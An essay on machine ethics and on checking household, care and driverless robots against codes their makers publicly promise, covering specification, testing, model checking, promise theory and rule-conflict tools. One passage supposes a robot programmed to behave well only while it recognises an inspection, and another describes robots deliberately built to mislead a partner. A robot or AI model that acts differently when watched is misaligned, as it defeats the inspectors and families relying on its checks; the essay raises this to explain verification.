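# Machine ethics and the verification of robots against the codes promised for them

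## Robots in daily life, their codes, and what verification means

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave towards people and how to make them behave that way. The older ethics of using machines treats a machine as a tool and holds only its user responsible for good conduct, which fits badly when a machine runs for hours with nobody at the controls. Companies now sell and operate such machines, and some make public promises about how they will behave, for instance, that a household robot will stay out of the bedroom. Customers have no simple way to check whether these promises are true.

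In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) name three groups that need confirmation of a machine's conduct: its designers and engineers, its owners and users, and the regulators and insurers who must decide on what terms to accept it. What counts as good evidence depends on the group, since a proof that satisfies an engineer who can read the program may be of little use to the person who has to live with the robot.

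People imagined rules of conduct for machines before any machine could use them. In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published "Runaround", a story whose robots obey three laws. First, a robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey people's orders unless they would break the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so would break either of the other two. Asimov based many of his plots on ways the laws go wrong. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*, "A Question of Responsibility". He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and he wanted a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of Asimov's laws. In autumn 2005 the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium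 on how to build an ethical dimension into autonomous systems. The meeting led to *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection of essays edited by Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher.

### Autonomous machines among the public

Anderson and Anderson explain autonomy by comparing two vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary vacuum around a room, while a Roomba, a small robot cleaner, moves around the room on its own. They call a machine autonomous if, once people have designed it, it produces a substantial portion of its behaviour without human intervention. Charisi and colleagues describe autonomy similarly, as the capacity to operate and make decisions unsupervised to a certain extent. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and does not imply that the machine has purposes of its own.

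Industrial robots and automated trains have operated with some autonomy for half a century. As Charisi and colleagues point out, these machines either worked in a space set apart from people or lacked the power to damage their surroundings. Driverless cars travel among people and can cause damage, but many robots are still restricted in at least one of these ways. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Most of these repeat a single task in a factory. Humanoid robots may also be kept apart from people. When BMW tested one for ten months at its plant in South Carolina, where it fetched sheet-metal parts for welding, the company added safety barriers and partitions.

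Driverless taxis provide the firmest numbers on machines that work among the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that April that the service was providing more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 American cities. By the end of October, Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) gave the number of cities as 15. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from California's Public Utilities Commission to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. Wing, another Alphabet company, is expanding its drone deliveries across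 the United States with Walmart and the delivery firm DoorDash.

The numbers for homes are smaller and less reliable. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots of all kinds in 2024, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Shipped robots are not necessarily doing useful work, and few of these are likely to be doing household chores. In September 2026, the Californian company Figure tested its humanoids on three chores (tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds) in 30 homes they had not encountered in training. It reported that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, but Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that the company's figures have had no independent peer review. Another American company, 1X, has been taking pre-orders since October 2025 for a $20,000 home humanoid called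 NEO, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026.

Most robots that help older or ill people are early products or still being studied. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots for older people, covering emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety.

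### Moor's four kinds of machine

These machines differ in how much ethics enters into the way they work. Most writers in the field still use the philosopher James Moor's classification, which Anderson and Anderson present with his examples.

An *ethical-impact agent* is a machine whose operation does people good or harm, whatever its program contains. In Qatar, robot jockeys freed young boys from slavery by replacing them as riders of racing camels. The robots had this effect even though they only steer camels and nothing in them concerns children or slavery.

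An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine designed to avoid unethical results. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and a cash machine that cheats neither the bank nor its customers. The designers had the ethical principle in mind, and the machine simply complies with it.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical rules and uses them to reason. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves and rates each one by how much it helps towards checkmate. The ethical agent would similarly represent its situation, list its possible actions and rate them by an ethical theory.

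A *full ethical agent* can make ethical judgments and has the consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) that people have, or think they have. Adult humans are the standard example. Moor left open whether a future machine could be a full ethical agent. The philosopher Steve Torrance has argued that none could, because he holds that only organic beings are genuinely sentient.

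For checking a machine, the most important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. An explicit agent stores its rules in a form that an inspector could, in principle, read. A cash machine is an implicit agent, so the inspector has to work out from its design or behaviour whether it respects the rule against cheating. Readable rules help, but a rule written in one part of a program is no evidence that the rest of the program acts on it. The distinction is also not always clear. Anderson and Anderson report the view that a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples) falls in a grey area between the two kinds if it has learned how to be ethical. Such a network may give sensible answers to ethical questions although nobody can identify the rule it applies.

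### Codes, programs and promises

A *code* here is a set of rules about how a machine should behave. A *program* is the software that runs the machine, including any parts that it has learned. Programmers often call the text of a program "code" too, which is unfortunate, because almost every difficulty in checking a robot comes from the differences between the two. A code may be only a few sentences long, while the program may run to millions of lines or contain a neural network that no one can read line by line. The maker can replace the program overnight without changing the code. Two robots with entirely different programs can follow the same code, or break it.

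Charisi and colleagues expect the requirements in robots' codes to come from regulators and standards bodies, from designers who want to go beyond the legal minimum, and from users with their own preferences. They report that Germany's transport ministry had said it would set a basic policy for driverless cars, which would rank damage to property against injury to people and forbid the car to classify people by traits such as size or age.

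A *promised code* is the code that a maker or operator has publicly said its machine will follow. 1X has made such promises about its robot NEO. At first, NEO can do only basic chores by itself. For harder ones, the owner may book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the robot remotely. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the employee can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled, and only after the owner approves the connection. Rings on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. 1X also promises to blur any people in the employee's view and to let the owner mark rooms the robot may not enter.

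Some of those promises, such as the one about forbidden rooms, apply only to the robot. The promise about connections also applies to the company's staff, so checking the robot's program would verify only part of it.

It helps to have one simple case to follow through the whole problem. Suppose that a company sells a care robot for older people who live alone. Both the company and the robot are invented. Its advertisements make three promises:

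1. The robot calls for help within one minute of a fall.
2. It turns its camera off when asked.
3. It never gives medicine beyond the prescription.

These sentences are the care robot's promised code. Its program is much larger, because it would need a component that recognises a person lying on the floor, probably trained on many images, as well as speech recognition, controls for a medicine dispenser and a way to place calls.

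The worries behind the fictional robot's rules are real. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video, presumably meant to make a simple reminder robot look appealing. The robot asks the woman in its care whether she has taken her medicine, has her show the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking her medicine. A relative watches over the internet, and the video gives no hint that the woman knows.

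None of the three rules is about collisions, which are a focus of most research on humanoid safety. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety: avoiding contact, yielding on impact, and coping with hardware faults and the robot's own falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical matters such as data protection. Makers therefore have less research to draw on when they promise privacy than when they promise to avoid collisions.

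### Specification, verification and validation

A promise in an advertisement is usually too vague to check, so engineers first turn it into a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to compare with what the machine does. The specification for the care robot's first rule might be: whenever the fall detector signals a fall, the robot calls the emergency contact within sixty seconds.

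*Verification* then establishes that the system meets its specification. For example, an engineer might show that every signal from the detector is followed by a call within sixty seconds.

*Validation* establishes that the specification matches what people wanted. In the example, the sixty seconds start when the detector gives its signal, but the resident's family surely wanted them to start when she hits the floor. If the detector took four minutes to register her fall, the robot could pass verification and still leave her without help for five minutes. Similarly, software that blurs every person in NEO's view would meet a specification about people, but as SMARTmania observes, the operator could still see letters lying on the table.

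There are two main ways to verify a robot. *Testing* runs the system in a sample of situations and compares the results with the specification. For example, staff might stage 500 falls in kitchens, bathrooms and corridors, and time the calls. *Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof or an exhaustive search instead of a sample. Its most popular form is *model checking*, which automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for violations of a stated property. For the third rule, a model checker might search every possible sequence of requests to the medicine dispenser and find none that makes the dispenser release a dose beyond the prescription.

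Testing and formal verification are each weak where the other is strong. A test can use the actual robot on an actual bathroom floor, but it can't show with certainty how the robot will handle falls that nobody staged. Small failure rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. Formal verification can rule out failures entirely, but only in what engineers have managed to describe mathematically. A proof about the dispenser's program does not cover a pharmacist who loads the wrong pills. Charisi and colleagues think it unrealistic to formally verify a complete, complex robot. They expect proofs to cover core parts of it under particular circumstances, with testing for the rest.

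Companies do not always use these words as engineers define them. Waymo describes its published crash statistics as "retrospective validation". It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had to adjust the human figures because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. The statistics are substantial evidence about outcomes, though they come from the operator. They do not show whether a car keeps to a given rule. A fleet could rarely crash and still break a promise about recording its passengers, for example. Waymo uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

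## How judging a machine differs from judging a person

Whether a robot keeps a stated rule is a narrower question than whether anyone has behaved well, but one incident can raise both. Suppose a care robot's camera stays on after the resident asks the robot to turn it off. Her son may have paid a technician to disable the command so that he could watch her. The company may have sold the robot knowing that the command often failed. Or the program may contain a mistake even though everyone acted decently.

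Ordinary ethics covers how the son treats his mother, and the ethics of technology covers how the company builds and sells its robots. The robot has broken its promised code however we judge the son or the company, and an engineer can establish that without knowing anything about either of them.

*Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) divides robot ethics into two branches. The larger branch concerns how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave to minimise the harm robots do through poor design, unsuitable use or misuse. It has already led to published principles and technical standards. The smaller branch, machine ethics, concerns how robots themselves can behave ethically. Its philosophers ask whether a machine could be ethical at all and which ethics it should follow, while its engineers try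 to build an ethical machine. Someone who checks a robot against its promised code is working in the smaller branch but can leave most of the philosophy aside, because the maker has already chosen the code.

A robot may also follow a bad code perfectly. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, describes an experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield with a shell game. One robot stood in for a person and had to go to the correct one of two shells, while a second robot signalled whenever the first was heading the wrong way. The researchers also programmed two less helpful versions of the second robot. One went to the correct shell first and blocked the way, and the other sent its partner to the wrong shell. They concluded that it is just as possible to program an unethical robot as an ethical one. If each version followed its own code, all three would pass verification, so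 people still have to argue about whether a code is good.

### What an inspector can do with a program

Suppose that one night the care robot gives the resident her painkiller twice. If a human carer had done this, an investigator could ask the carer why, look at her record and talk to her colleagues, but her answer might be mistaken or a lie. Nobody could repeat the same night to see whether she would do it again, and if they staged something similar, she would remember the first time.

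An engineer can copy the robot's program onto a second machine, load the log of that night (the clock, the prescription and the dispenser's sensor readings) and run it again. If it gives the second dose again, she can change one input at a time until it doesn't. Perhaps the second dose disappears when she removes the clock change from two back to one at the end of summer time, because the program had scheduled a tablet for half past one, which occurred twice that night. She can then read the scheduling instructions, correct the mistake and rerun the same night.

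The engineer can rerun the decision only if the robot recorded everything that influenced the program, including any random numbers it used, and the company lets her see the program. If a neural network made the decision, she can rerun it but may not be able to tell why it gave the result it did. There are also mathematical limits to what anyone can learn by inspecting programs. Even so, a rerun is a controlled experiment on past conduct that nobody can perform on a person.

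Motives also matter less in judging a robot. A carer may behave well only while the family is watching, so the family has to guess from her character what she does when they leave. A programmer could also write a robot that behaves well only during inspections, but the program would then contain an instruction that recognises an inspection, and an inspector with access to the program would have at least a chance of finding it.

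### Ten thousand copies

Copying a robot is easy, but it also copies any faults. Suppose a rare combination of events triggers a fault once in 10,000 working hours. A single robot that works ten hours a day would show it about once in 1,000 days, or a little under three years, and its owner might well put it down to bad luck. If the company has sold 10,000 robots, they work 100,000 hours a day between them, and the fault appears ten times a day. A laboratory that tested one robot for 1,000 hours before the launch would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault.

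Ten thousand human carers who each made a bad mistake once in 10,000 hours would also make ten a day, but their mistakes would have many causes, such as tiredness or a misread label, and would be scattered over the year. The robots' mistakes have one cause, so they may all happen at once. The clock fault would make the robots give a double dose on the same night to every resident with a tablet due at half past one.

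Because the robots share a program, one correction sent to all of them removes a fault everywhere, while retraining one careless carer does nothing about the others. Evidence about one robot's program also applies to every robot with the same version. A proof about the dispenser's program covers 10,000 dispensers, so it is reasonable to spend far more on it than on a thorough interview, from which an employer learns about only one carer.

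### Why blame does not work on a robot

People keep promises partly because they expect others to blame them if they don't. In a short essay published by AI4Europe (2021), the philosopher Vincent Müller argues that praise and blame only make sense for someone who could have acted otherwise and knew what they were doing. This is why people do not hold small children or dogs fully responsible. He says that kicking a car that won't run isn't very smart and doesn't hurt the car.

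Engineers train many robots with rewards and penalties, and a penalty in training changes what a learned system does by altering its program. Once the robot is in the resident's home, though, her anger makes no difference to it unless she complains to the company and someone there changes the program. Blame may work on the company, because it has a reputation and money to lose.

Because a robot cannot be deterred, the code itself matters more. A carer who has never heard a rule against reading a resident's letters aloud to visitors still knows that the family would be furious, and fear of such disapproval restrains her in many situations that nobody thought to list. A robot has no such fear, so only its program and training can keep it from reading the letters aloud.

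### Who makes the promise and who judges it

Promise theory, which researchers developed with networks of computers in mind, offers a way to make sense of saying that a robot has kept or broken a promise, even though a robot does not give its word. In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) write that a promise needs a promiser, a promisee and a body, which describes what the promiser undertakes and how much of it. It also has a scope, which is the set of people or machines that know about it. An intention becomes a promise when its holder makes it known to someone else. It remains a promise even if the promiser is lying and has a hidden intention that is incompatible with it.

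For the care robot, the company is the promiser and the buyer is the promisee. One of the bodies, or things promised, is that the camera turns off on request. The scope includes everyone who has seen the advertisement. Customers don't need to know whether the company was sincere, because they can check an insincere promise just as well as a sincere one.

Bergstra and Burgess apply the idea of a promise to objects. The coloured bands on a resistor, a small electronic component, promise a resistance of 500 ohms to within 5%, and engineers don't ask whether the resistor can think. They suggest that one can imagine an intelligent agent who promises on the object's behalf. This seems to conflict with the basic principle in Burgess's *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) that no agent may make a promise on behalf of another.

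One can probably reconcile the two by asking how much control the maker has. Burgess treats an agent as something whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine. A resistor's behaviour is simple enough that its manufacturer can safely promise what it will do. That promise is harder to make for a robot that responds to whatever happens in a stranger's kitchen. The company can easily promise that it has tested the dispenser or that it will correct faults within a week, because these are its own actions. But when it promises that the robot will *never* give medicine beyond the prescription, it claims a degree of control that it may not have, and it could find out by verifying the robot.

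People may also disagree about whether the company has kept its word. Bergstra and Burgess define keeping a promise relative to whoever assesses it. The promiser has kept a promise in absolute terms only if everyone in the promise's scope thinks so, and has broken it only if, from every reasonable point of view, the promiser has not kept it and no longer will. Suppose the robot responds to "camera off" by closing a shutter over the lens while a depth sensor continues to track the resident's outline. The company thinks it has kept its promise, and the resident thinks it hasn't. If both views are reasonable, the company has neither kept the promise in absolute terms nor broken it. A specification written beforehand, stating which sensors must lose power, would leave little room for this dispute.

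The theory also shows why customers have reason to want more than a promise. Bergstra and Burgess imagine a provider who sells a computing machine with claims about its speed and energy use. Disappointed users could treat the claims as scientific hypotheses and try to correct them, but they usually don't know how the provider arrived at them. In practice they can only trust the provider less next time. A family that buys a care robot is in the same position, except that it may learn of a broken promise about falls only after someone has fallen and spent the night on the floor. Verification provides some evidence before the first fall, even if the company is too new to have a record that would justify trust.

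Michael Anderson goes further in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). He finds it hard to see how anyone could guarantee the ethical behaviour of systems produced by deep learning, and he thinks people are unlikely to accept them without a guarantee. That prediction looks doubtful, since Waymo's passengers already accept driverless taxis that depend on learned systems and come with no such guarantee. Many people will apparently settle for good crash statistics, even though these cannot show whether a car keeps a particular promise.

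Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, list four ways a promise can end: the promiser keeps it, breaks it or withdraws it, or it becomes outdated. The company has not fully kept a promise about what its robot will never do until the robot is out of service, so a check today does not show whether next year's program will comply. If the company announces that the camera will now stay on at night, it has withdrawn its promise, and the family can decide whether to keep the robot. But if it makes the change in an unannounced update, the promise still stands, and the company breaks it every night the camera stays on.

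Finally, many of the people around a robot never agreed to anything. In Burgess's account, one agent can expect to influence another only if the other accepts its offer. He calls an attempt to force acceptance an *imposition* and compares it to throwing someone a ball without arranging it first. The buyer of the care robot has accepted the company's terms, and perhaps the resident has too, but the visiting nurse and the neighbour's child have not, and they may never have heard of the promise about the camera.

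Burgess also holds that whoever relies on a promise is responsible for doing so, because they could have chosen another provider or arranged a backup. This is sensible for a firm that buys computing services, but not for a pedestrian, who has no say in which company's cars drive down her street. Burgess remarks that an agent with no alternative has effectively promised away its independence, but the pedestrian has promised nothing. She never agreed to the conduct of human drivers either, but she can assume that most of them have passed a driving test and are afraid of prison. With a driverless car, someone with access to the evidence has to check it for her.

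### When a breach is a defect

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue that Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents affects how people should understand a breach. They define an implicit agent as one that meets an expectation because it lacks the ability to violate it, so if it does violate the expectation, something is wrong with the product. In their example, a toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, and nobody accuses it of attempted murder. An explicit agent evaluates its possible actions itself, and its designers rely on this ability to get good behaviour, so it can do something wrong without being defective.

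One argument for building a machine of the explicit kind is that the most important norms are too vague, and depend too much on context, for anyone to turn them into a complete list of forbidden actions. For example, a driverless car may be able to prevent a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule, and most people would want it to do so.

They also imagine a robotic floor cleaner whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. The manufacturer could sell it as an implicit agent, for use only under supervision. If it then pushed a toddler, the blame, if any, would go to people, such as the developers or the parents. The manufacturer could instead build a cleaner that predicts the consequences of its movements and generally avoids dangerous ones. This cleaner might well be safer, but there would still be no guarantee. If it did push a toddler, they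 write, it would need a good excuse, and without one it would have done wrong.

They also state the distinction formally. Of the actions open to a machine at a given moment, the set *R* contains those that are right by the standards people expect it to meet, *P* those that the machine treats as permitted, and *C* those that would show that the machine does not work as its manufacturer promised. They assume that no right action is in *C*, and that any action ethically equivalent to a right one is also right.

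The machine is an implicit agent at that moment if:

- all the actions in *P* are ethically equivalent by people's standards, so that the machine never has to tell better permitted actions from worse ones;
- the actions outside *P* are exactly those in *C*;
- every action in *P* is also in *R*.

It is an explicit agent if:

- whenever it permits an action, it also permits every action that is ethically equivalent by people's standards;
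- it never treats a right action and a wrong one as equivalent;
- at least one available action is wrong but not in *C*.

No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit agent. In an implicit agent, every action outside *P* is a malfunction. Right actions are never malfunctions, so they all lie inside *P*. Everything in *P* is also right, so *P* and *R* are the same set, and every wrong action is a malfunction. But an explicit agent must have at least one wrong action open to it that is not a malfunction.

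For an implicit agent, the engineer tries to guarantee that certain behaviour never occurs. For an explicit agent, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think she can guarantee only that certain considerations will always enter into the decision. Beyond that, people have to watch the machine over time and revise their theory of how it decides, much as they do with each other. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues don't think it helps to ask the machine for its reasons, because several ethical theories may recommend the same action, and a machine could produce a respectable justification that had nothing to do with what caused its behaviour.

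Moor applied these terms according to what goes on inside the machine, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want a definition that an outside observer can apply, because complex systems are often opaque. Under their definition, if an engineer proves that the floor cleaner never pushes anyone down the stairs, the cleaner counts as implicit, however much ethical reasoning its program contains. A machine with readable rules and a proof that it obeys them could therefore be explicit for Moor and implicit for them.

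The definition of *C* limits how far a company can use this argument to excuse an unreliable robot. The company might call the robot an explicit agent and describe each breach as an error of judgement, but *C* contains whatever shows that the machine does not work as promised. The care robot's third rule is that it never gives medicine beyond the prescription. If it gives an extra tablet, it has not worked as promised, whatever its reasoning. The company would have more freedom if it had promised only that the robot "takes good care" of the resident's medicine. So where there is a promised code, the room for innocent breaches depends mainly on how definite the promises are, and customers would do well to read them with this in mind.

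### What people expect of robots

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) examined whether people want robots to follow the norms they apply to each other. They describe the study as the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants considered a dilemma in which four people will die unless the agent, either a human or a robot, takes an action that kills one other person. The researchers collected judgments of whether the agent's choice was permissible, whether it was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

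Participants expected the robot more than the human to sacrifice one person to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for the human, but they blamed a human who made it more than one who did nothing.

Later work supports this asymmetry. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and humans more for action than for inaction. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compares participants in Japan and the United States. The two groups differed somewhat in how they treated robots as moral agents and in which norms they applied to them, but both put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. Malle and Scheutz co-wrote all these papers, so replications by other groups would be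 valuable.

The results call for caution because the participants judged an imaginary robot in an imaginary emergency, and each may have pictured a different machine. A care robot is also unlikely ever to face such a dilemma. The details of the dilemma could matter too. In the 2015 version, the one death was a side effect of saving the four, but Scheutz and Malle also studied a version in which the agent uses the one person as a means to save the others.

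Still, the experiments are evidence against writing a code by taking the norms for a human carer and replacing "carer" with "robot". In the dilemma, a seemingly uncontroversial rule that a robot must never take any action that injures someone would make the robot stand by, which participants blamed it for doing. Whoever validates a code should therefore ask people about the robot itself, preferably about situations it will often face.

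It is also unclear whether human conduct is a good standard for machines. Winfield and colleagues discuss the comparative Moral Turing Test, which Allen and others proposed. A judge sees pairs of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and decides which action in each pair is less moral. The machine passes if the judge picks the person's action more often. Allen and his co-authors recognised that this standard may be too low, because people often behave badly and are likely to tolerate harmful decisions much less from a machine than from another person.

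Anderson and Anderson proposed asking ethicists to judge a machine's decisions. In one run of their Ethical Turing Test, five ethicists said whether they agreed with a machine's decisions in several domains, and agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most disputed domain concerned whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's treatment decision as final or try to change the patient's mind.

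A promised code sets a standard that does not depend on how a robot compares with people. A robot that gave a double dose half as often as the average nurse would outperform that nurse, but it would still violate a code that prohibited double doses. Whether a company was wise to promise more than any nurse could deliver is a separate question.

### Objections to the whole enterprise

Some critics doubt that a robot's compliance with a code has anything to do with ethics. Winfield and colleagues report the complaint that the "ethical" robots built so far are only "safety plus" machines, with a somewhat wider range of safe behaviour. They reply with the example of someone who stops a child, absorbed in her phone, from walking into a large hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but it is also a moral act, because the person foresaw the harm and acted out of care for her. They concede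 that robots have no intentions, but argue that designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions.

This reply is too broad, since it would also apply to a guard rail around the hole, which embodies someone's good intentions too. Sharkey thinks researchers have used words like "ethical" and "moral" without enough justification for behaviour that has more to do with safety. We can check whether the camera is off without settling this question. The label matters more in an advertisement, where "ethical robot" suggests a lot without committing the seller to anything that anyone could check.

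Génova and colleagues (2023), in *Do androids dream of being good people?*, argue that ethics is more than following a code, whether programmers write the code or a machine learns it from examples. They argue that people use reason to identify which problems are worth solving, as well as to solve them. In their view, an ethical life aims at being a good person, which involves responding to each individual as unique, and no formula can capture this.

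They also describe three difficulties in programming a rule like Asimov's first law. The robot has to recognise who counts as human. It has to foresee the consequences of its actions, and it is unclear how far ahead it should look, since a killer robot could arrange for its victim to die a week later. It also has to assign numerical values to those consequences. A child-care robot would need to weigh the pleasure of a game against that of a sweet, and both against health and education, with weights bound to be rather arbitrary.

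They argue that learning from people's answers does not solve the problem. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should hit, collected 40 million responses. A machine trained on them would reproduce majority opinion, including its biases. Even choosing whom to ask requires ethical judgement, such as whether to exclude sadists.

They may well be right about ethics, but the company never promised that its robot would be a good person. A promised code requires only that the robot do the right thing. They allow that robots can perhaps learn to do this, and they think it important that robots do. Their three difficulties are a more practical problem, and they get worse as a rule becomes more general. "Never harm anyone" raises all three. "Never give medicine beyond the prescription" requires no theory of who counts as human, no forecast beyond the next dose, and no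 comparison except between numbers of tablets. This is a good reason to promise narrow things, though narrow rules will leave out much of what a resident cares about.

Müller objects that machine ethics misunderstands what machines are. He writes a rule first in symbols (if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1) and then in ordinary language (brake for any human on the road who isn't moving). People tend to hear an obligation in the second version, although the two are the same. A toaster implements the same rule by turning on its heating coils if someone has pressed the button and the sensor is not too hot, and no one thinks the toaster is under an obligation. Müller argues that machines can be good only in the way a knife can, by serving their purpose well. He concludes that their makers' obligation to contribute to the overall good is what remains.

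One can accept nearly all of this and still want to check robots. Sharkey notes that Anderson and Anderson, too, separate performing the right action from being morally responsible for it. Müller's own rule, as he writes it, does not apply the brake for someone who is walking across the road, because then M = 1, so the car will not stop unless another rule covers her. An inspector can find this gap without deciding whether cars have obligations. If the makers are responsible, as Müller says, somebody still has to check what they have made.

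In their 2019 article "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents", Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine the usual reasons for building machines with moral reasoning, including that such machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, reason better than people and teach us about morality. They find these reasons inadequate and argue that commercial development of these machines should not go further until machine ethicists provide better ones.

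Some of the reasons for building machines that reason morally look weak. Preventing harm is a reason to make machines safe, but a gas boiler that shuts off when its flame goes out prevents harm without any moral reasoning. Susan Anderson's hope, in Anderson and colleagues, that the work will make people clearer about ethics is a reason to do research but hardly one to sell robots. The criticism is aimed at machines that reason morally, though, and the care robot's dispenser could keep its rule with a lock and a counter. If companies followed the advice and built only these simpler machines, their promises would still need checking, but the checking would be easier.

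Sharkey reaches a similar conclusion from the state of the technology. She thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to keep trying to give them that competence. But such situations also arise in ordinary work. Suppose the resident falls, is not badly hurt, and begs the robot not to call anyone because she is afraid her family will move her to a nursing home. The first rule requires the robot to call within a minute. A robot with no moral reasoning will make the call, because the company decided the matter when it wrote the rule, and the resident can at least know this before she lets the robot into her home.

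## Writing a code so that it can be checked

The company advertises that its care robot will call for help within one minute of a fall, but two engineers working from that promise could build robots that behave differently. They might disagree about whether sliding off a chair counts as a fall, whom the robot should call, and what it should do if the resident says she is fine. To turn the advertisement into a specification, the company has to define the event that triggers the rule, the required response, the time limit and the exceptions.

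The advertisement's rule for falls words the trigger, response and time limit loosely and gives no exceptions. Taken literally, it requires the robot to call for help even when the resident trips on the rug and gets straight up. The programmer has to fill these gaps. If she does so privately, she writes part of the ethical code herself, and an inspector will not know what to compare the robot with.

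### Rules with "when", "then" and "unless"

SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, are one way to fill the gaps openly. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users can write them together. The group starts with a principle that is too abstract for a robot to apply, such as respect for a person's autonomy. It then chooses a proxy, something concrete that stands in for the principle, such as asking for the person's assent. Finally, it matches the proxy to something the robot can do, in this case recognising whether the person has agreed.

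A rule in this form tells the robot what to do when something happens and how quickly, and an "unless" clause gives any exception and what to do instead. The vocabulary consists of *events*, which happen at an instant and begin with a capital letter, and *measures*, which the robot can look up when it needs them and which begin with a small letter. Calinescu and colleagues use the example of ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and can call emergency support. Two of its rules are:

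- `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`
- `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

The second rule also has an "unless" clause for when a person on the floor refuses help. The robot checks for refusal with the measure `humanAssents`. The response then becomes `not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. A time limit after "not" sets how long the action is banned, so the robot must not call for four minutes.

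Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Under one much-discussed rule, a healthcare robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but if she is also highly distressed, it must open them anyway. In SLEEC rules, the outermost exception that applies takes precedence, so the exception for distress overrides the one for undress.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) prefer to avoid the word "unless". Some earlier formalisations treat it as a logical "or", which they argue leads to inconsistencies as exceptions accumulate. That reading can fail even with one exception. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" becomes "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed", which is still true if the robot opens them while she is undressed. They write the rule, with a further exception for high distress, as a chain of conditions: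 if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, leave them closed; else, open them.

### Finding rules that clash

People from different professions can easily write rules that are sensible one by one and impossible to follow together. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that looks for five faults in a set of rules:

- **Vacuous conflict:** triggering a rule always leads to a breach of some rule.
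- **Situational conflict:** triggering a rule leads to an unavoidable breach in some situations.
- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would not allow the robot to do anything new.
- **Over-restriction:** the robot cannot do something it is meant to do without breaking a rule.
- **Insufficiency:** the robot can keep every rule and still do something that people wanted to prevent.

The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for sequences of events that satisfy them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines a situational conflict as a situation in which the robot has kept every rule so far but cannot continue without breaking one. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a redundant rule, which says that a robot must examine a patient's state when it meets her. The rule adds nothing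 if one rule already requires the robot to form the intention to examine her when they meet and another requires it to carry out that intention.

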